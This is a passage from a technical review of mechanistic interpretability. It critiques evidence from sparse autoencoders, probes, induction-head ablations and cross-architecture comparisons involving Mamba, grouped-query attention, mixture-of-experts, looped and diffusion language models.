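The same few features are active, but their directions are now the columns of WD. An SAE can find these directions, and each will respond to something recognisable in the text. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found evidence that random MLP layers may even make the activations look sparser. They did not establish which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

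In the random models, many features responded to just one token. The labelling model described one such feature as responding to people or entities that have authority over something, but in all three of the feature's printed examples, "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", the only active token was "Stark".

This suggests a measure that can separate the two kinds of model. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its activation that falls on token t across its top examples. The entropy

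H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models it generally stayed lower. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the control had it as well. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate labels.

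Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average label score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Their result also doesn't show how much an SAE's own training matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on trained language models by comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some parameters fixed at, or held near, random values. The ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts with a single feature in 21, and at editing the model's behaviour in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that the random versions are equally good.

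### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, a thousand tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the principal components of each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several did at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The correction wouldn't help with an effect that is well above chance but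 no larger than in a random network.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the salmon had no information about the photographs, while even an untrained transformer passes on information about its input. A probe can detect that information, but its success doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on a null model, such as a copy of the network with random weights. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained copy, and each control tests something different. When the researchers applied such a test to probing, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. The same check shows when an alignment map is flexible enough to fit an algorithm to an untrained network.

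The paper calls this "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network and all beat the random one. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and ask whether their experiments could single out one explanation.

### Testing the label "induction head"

The label "induction head" often implies both that an attention head copies the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and that the model uses this copying to learn from examples in its prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained language models that provide much of the data for testing both claims.

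The first claim implies that if a model is given 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, a sequence it has never seen, an induction head should attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. A head that spread its attention evenly would put only about 1.4% of it there. Sabry and Belz scored their models' heads for copying on a scale up to 1. The best heads scored nearly 1 in the two smaller models but well below 0.5 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so copying may be only part of what its best heads do.

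For the second claim, they removed the top-scoring induction heads in each layer and measured accuracy on 19 tasks taught by example. The baseline was removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. They tested models trained on ordinary text and models whose training also included short passages of repeated random tokens, meant to encourage induction. The table gives the change as a percentage of the original accuracy.

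| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With repeated passages: induction heads | With repeated passages: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

In the largest model trained on ordinary text, removing induction heads had an effect 15.5 percentage points larger than removing random heads, so the second claim passes this test. The baseline is noisy, though. Removing random heads from the smallest model raised its accuracy by 17%, so comparing the induction heads with many random sets would be better.

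Sabry and Belz conclude that the repeated passages produced more copying activity without making the models rely on it more. The raw losses are smaller in every model trained with the passages, which supports this. But subtracting the random baseline reverses the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the loss is 14.1 points with the passages and 10.4 without them.

The test also doesn't rule out the rival label, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude the FV heads from the ablation. Repeating it with those heads left in place would help settle the question. If the loss shrank from 19.5% to about 4%, the model would be relying on heads that happen to do both jobs. If it stayed near 19.5%, copying would be a better explanation, and the loss should then be greatest on tasks where the answer is already in the prompt, such as picking a word from a list.

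## Which findings carry over between architectures

Sabry and Belz tested the label "induction head" only in transformers. Extending such a finding to another architecture raises three separate questions: whether researchers can apply the same tool, whether it finds the same features, and whether the network uses those features in the same way. For example, a linear probe can run on any network's activations, and it may find a word's gender in two networks even if only one of them uses that information.

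Whether a finding carries over also depends on what counts as "the same" component in two models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways in which components can correspond: they can behave alike, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random seeds for each size. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps in every size, but their positions varied more. A claim about a particular head in a particular layer may therefore fail even in the same model trained with a different seed.

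### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Mamba is a prominent alternative to the transformer. An attention head can look back at every earlier token, whereas Mamba compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. For one entry of the state, the update is roughly

hₜ = exp(aΔₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

and the output is Cₜhₜ. Here xₜ is the input and a is a negative number fixed by training, while Bₜ, Cₜ and the timestep Δₜ depend on the current token. If a is −1, a timestep of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value and a timestep of 3 keeps only 5%. The timestep therefore controls how much Mamba forgets and how strongly it writes the new token into its state. Models of this kind are known as state-space models.

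In 2024, several groups tried interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes some of these studies. Sharma and others adapted a method for locating and editing facts, and traced factual associations to the middle layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the circuit analysis of the name-prediction task. Paulo and others tested steering and a method that turns intermediate activations into next-word predictions. Barez and colleagues say that such adaptations have had varying success.

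Mamba has a residual stream, so probes, PCA and SAEs need little adaptation. Methods that rely on attention patterns need more, because Mamba has no attention weights. Researchers can get a substitute by applying the update repeatedly, which gives the influence of token s on a later position t:

αₜₛ = Cₜ · exp(a(Δₛ₊₁ + … + Δₜ)) · ΔₛBₛ

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds up these values over the entries of the state and uses the totals in place of attention weights. The two are not equivalent, because a transformer head's weights must add up to 1 and Mamba has no such constraint. A transformer head with nothing useful to look up therefore still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token.

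Mohan and colleagues also steered seven state-space models by multiplying selected activations, and report an average gain of 8.27% across six benchmarks. Mamba's largest reported gain was on an instruction-following test. But in a separate comparison of layers, their chosen intervention did not change Mamba's accuracy on that test, which stayed at 72.5%.

An intervention with the same name can also be a different operation in another architecture. When Jiang and Zhang set the timestep to zero in the first version of Mamba, they removed it entirely. In Mamba-2, the corresponding intervention removed only the part that depends on the current token and left a learned offset. A larger effect in the first version may therefore reflect a stronger intervention. A tool can also run without error on recurrent memory and still fail, as linear probes did on the scale-based code in small GRUs.

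### Matching features in Mamba and transformers

*Towards Universality* (2024) compared SAE features in Mamba and a transformer. It matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most, and found that most features were quite similar. The two models also had comparable induction circuits, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position later. The paper acknowledges that SAEs capture only some of a model's features and that the rest may differ more.

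Two studies from 2026 report very different figures for how many features carry over between Mamba and a transformer. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with features in Pythia. Mohan and colleagues report that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and GPT-2.

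| | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mamba-130M, Pythia-70M | Mamba-130M, GPT-2 small |
| Text | 10 million tokens of Wikipedia | WikiText-2 |
| Size of SAE | 12,288 features for Mamba, 32,768 for Pythia | 230 dimensions |
| Result | 99.98% aligned | 5% transferable |

The 99.98% figure depends on a lenient criterion. Nagaraj and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active on each token, and scored a pair of features by

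J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

The researchers kept the best match for each Mamba feature and called it aligned if J was above 0.35. They chose this cut-off after seeing that the best matches ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that they coincide on about 52% of their active tokens, and even the highest score, 0.41, means only 58%.

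Features that are active very often can pass this test by chance. If a Pythia feature is active on almost every token, its J with any Mamba feature is about the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. A Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens would count as aligned, whatever the two features represent. It is suspicious that 12,285 best matches all fall between 0.35 and 0.41, since genuine matches should range from poor to nearly perfect.

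Nagaraj and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with those of random pairs of features. That baseline would be too easy to beat, because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates. It would be fairer to shuffle the tokens for one model, which preserves how often each feature is active, and then search for the best matches again.

Unequal dictionary sizes also complicate the comparison. A larger Pythia dictionary makes it more likely that each Mamba feature will have a match, and a smaller Mamba dictionary may force unrelated patterns into one feature. For example, one Mamba feature responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, but its closest Pythia match responded only to line breaks after timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba combines these patterns because its state has limited room, but they acknowledge that the smaller dictionary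 could be responsible.

The 5% figure is no more reliable. Mohan and colleagues report it without a test for which features count as transferable. Their SAE also compresses 768 dimensions into 230, whereas SAEs usually expand them. Each of its features therefore probably mixes several concepts and would be hard to match one to one. They trained GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, while Mamba was trained on a much broader collection of text, so training data may account for part of the difference.

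The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because two features could be active on the same tokens and still affect the output differently. Nagaraj and colleagues measured only whether features were active together. Mohan and colleagues report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23. A better comparison would use models trained on the same text, dictionaries of equal size, and two transformers trained from different seeds as a baseline. Patching the matched features would show whether they affect the output in the same way.

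### Similarity before and after the decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. All the models were transformers, so the differences between them are smaller than those between a transformer and Mamba. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each question and compared models using CKA. If the rows of X and Y are the centred activations of two models on the same questions, then

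CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, but findings about later reasoning probably won't.

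The high similarity before the decision (0.875) is weak evidence of shared learning. Untrained models scored 0.864 against one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. CKA can also be well above zero for unrelated activations. For n questions, two sets of unrelated random activations spread evenly over d dimensions score about d/(n + d), which is 0.72 for 800 questions and 2,048 dimensions. Real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, so their baseline would be lower, but the 0.875 still needs to be compared with it.

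The drop to 0.274 is also hard to interpret. A probe that predicts whether a model will be right may only be detecting how hard the question is, so it may not identify the layer where the model selects an answer. Later activations depend on the words a model is about to produce, and the models have different vocabularies. Two models could use the same procedure but store the result in different forms. Usama and Chang also report an average similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.274 after the decision.

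One experiment tested whether a signal shared between models affects their answers. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions changed 5.5% of answers to questions that most models got right. This is evidence that the models rely little on those directions, but it doesn't establish that the models reason differently from one another.

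### Heads that share keys and values

Similarity scores for whole layers can also hide differences between attention heads. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the match determines how much of that earlier token's value the head copies. In ordinary attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, to save memory. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two KV heads per layer, so six query heads share each KV head.

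In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that circuits are easier to find when attention heads share keys and values, as they do in grouped-query attention. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, by removing heads one at a time in order of importance and counting how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the performance. Each table cell lists the models from smallest to largest.

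| Task | Pythia (0.16, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the repeated-token task at all, so its first entry for that task means little. Venkatesh also gives a figure of eight for facts in the smallest Qwen model.

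The two columns count different things, because removing one KV head in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts every query head that uses it. Six removals can therefore affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 heads removed from Pythia-1.4B. By this count, the repeated-token circuit no longer looks more concentrated in Qwen. The difference for facts remains large, with six query heads in Qwen and 50 in Pythia.

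In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for names and facts is in the first attention layer, and removing all attention in that layer lowered accuracy on facts by 97.2% and 92.8%. Every later layer depends on the first one, so the damage may come from disrupting the whole computation. Removing a random head from a middle layer did no damage, but that doesn't rule out general damage from removing attention in the first layer. Measuring the effect on unrelated text would be more informative.

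Ordinary attention doesn't always spread a task over many heads either. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the factual questions that all three Pythia models answered correctly, but only four on the larger set that it answered correctly itself. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompt formats for the factual questions differed between the families too.

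Usama and Chang seem to find the opposite pattern. They zeroed individual attention heads at three depths in six models and recorded how many of 30 correct answers changed. Zeroing the most influential head changed 43–63% of answers in the models they label as having ordinary attention, but 20% in those they label as grouped-query.

However, two of the four models in the first group are Qwen2.5 models, which, according to Venkatesh, all use grouped-query attention. With these labels corrected, the apparent difference between the attention types largely disappears, since the maximum ranges from 20% to 63% under grouped-query attention and is 43% and 47% for the two remaining models.

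Even with correct labels, both results could hold in one model. Usama and Chang zeroed the output of one query head at a time, leaving the keys and values it shared available to the other heads. Suppose six query heads share a KV head, and each query head contributes 1 to the score for the right answer. Zeroing one query head lowers the score by 1, but removing the KV head lowers it by 6. A controlled study would train the same model twice, changing only the type of attention, as Zhong and colleagues did for modular addition. It would then remove query heads and KV heads separately.

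### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

If heads in two models don't correspond one to one, it may still be possible to learn a translation between them. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with models of different sizes from the same family. They started with a list s of importance scores for the components of the smaller model, and learned a matrix W that turns it into scores for the larger one:

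ŝ = sW

During training, the researchers kept high-scoring components of the larger model close to their normal activations and moved the others towards activations from a corrupted prompt. They adjusted W to keep the model's output close to normal with as few high-scoring components as possible.

The best results came from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. With W trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average for preserving the model's behaviour across circuit sizes. Circuits found directly in the larger model scored 0.38, and random ones 0.25. Most of the advantage came from two arithmetic tasks, where the direct method did no better than random.

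The smaller model's scores add information, since scrambling them lowered the average to about 0.30. This check matters because W is learned from interventions on the larger model and could simply identify components that are useful for every task. Transfer was weaker between models further apart in size and much weaker in the Qwen2.5 family, so even this relatively easy kind of transfer is unreliable.

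### Different sets of heads for one behaviour in Mamba-2

A predicted circuit can also be correct without being the only possible one. Jiang and Zhang found this problem while studying how Mamba handles line breaks and the start-of-text marker. The timestep is unusually large at these boundaries, a pattern they call the state sink. The first version of Mamba computes a separate timestep for each channel, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and computes one timestep per head.

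The researchers selected two sets of heads. Set A contained heads whose timestep signal was high at the start marker but not at other kinds of boundary, and set B contained the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 heads in set B were also in set A. The researchers then switched off each set and compared the increase in loss with the increase from switching off random sets of the same size. An increase of 1 means that the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

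| Heads switched off | Loss on the first eight tokens | Loss on line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | +1.70 | +6.79 |
| Set B | +2.40 | +7.34 |
| Set A without the shared heads | +0.82 | +6.58 |
| Set B without the shared heads | −0.16 | +1.68 |

For line breaks, each set still matters without the shared heads, so neither selection method found all the important heads. For the first eight tokens, the 13 shared heads account for most of set B's effect. In a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, only set B still has a positive effect without the shared heads.

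These results support the conclusion that a set of heads can have a large effect and still be only part of the mechanism. They don't establish that Mamba-2 has two complete circuits for one behaviour, because two halves of a single circuit would give similar results, as the two inputs of an AND network do under noising. Denoising each set separately would test whether either is enough to produce the behaviour.

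The signal used to select the heads also does little to explain why they matter. Changing the part of the timestep that depends on the current token moved the loss by at most 0.16, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. In a test of retrieving a fact from a text of 1,024 tokens, the model succeeded in all 30 trials both normally and with a random set of heads switched off, but in none with set A, which was the same size, switched off.

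Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing a timestep makes one Mamba-2 head handle several kinds of boundary. To test whether larger units alone could explain this, they grouped the channels of the original Mamba at random. About 29–30% of the groups still specialised in the start marker, compared with 5% of heads in Mamba-2. This rules out unit size as a simple explanation, but the models also differ in training data and other design choices.

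### Mixture-of-experts, looped and diffusion models

Many current language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one large MLP with several smaller ones, the experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that this routing complicates activation patching, because changing an activation can make later routers choose different experts. The measured effect then combines the effect of the information in the patched activation with the effect of running different experts. Repeating the experiment with the later routers held to their original choices could separate the two.

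The number of possible paths also makes circuits harder to search for. A layer can select 8 of 256 experts in about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes a method for interpreting the router's choices, meant for use alongside existing tools for attention and MLPs.

Individual experts in mixture-of-experts models may be easier to understand than ordinary MLP layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated patterns than neurons in ordinary MLPs, and that the difference grows as the router selects a smaller share of the experts. The experts mostly specialised in narrow linguistic or semantic operations rather than broad subjects or single tokens. However, a researcher still has to explain why the router selected a particular expert.

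Looped models reuse the same block of layers several times before producing each token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of many such models settle into a repeating cycle, in which each layer's attention pattern stays the same from one pass to the next. Each pass repeats stages of processing similar to those of an entire ordinary transformer. Findings about early and late layers in ordinary transformers may therefore apply to early and late layers within the block, though not to layers counted across all passes.

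Interventions on looped models need more care, because changing a layer's weights affects every pass through that layer, while patching an activation directly affects only one pass. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping a single layer considerably damaged a fully looped model's performance on two tasks, more than it did for the other models compared. The paper concludes that the looped model's computation depends more on the order of its layers.

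Looped models also differ in how they keep track of the prompt. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examines eight models from four families and distinguishes those that carry the prompt only in the looped state from those that reread it on each pass. In a model that rereads the prompt, the next pass could restore information that a patch has removed, so a patch that has no effect would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The paper describes the analysis of looped models as still in its infancy.

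Diffusion language models start from a noisy or incomplete response and refine many tokens over several steps. Activation patching usually measures the score of one next token, but a diffusion model can revise several positions at once, so researchers have to choose which positions and refinement steps to measure. Barez and colleagues report early work on the attention patterns and internal representations of diffusion models, but say that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of them.
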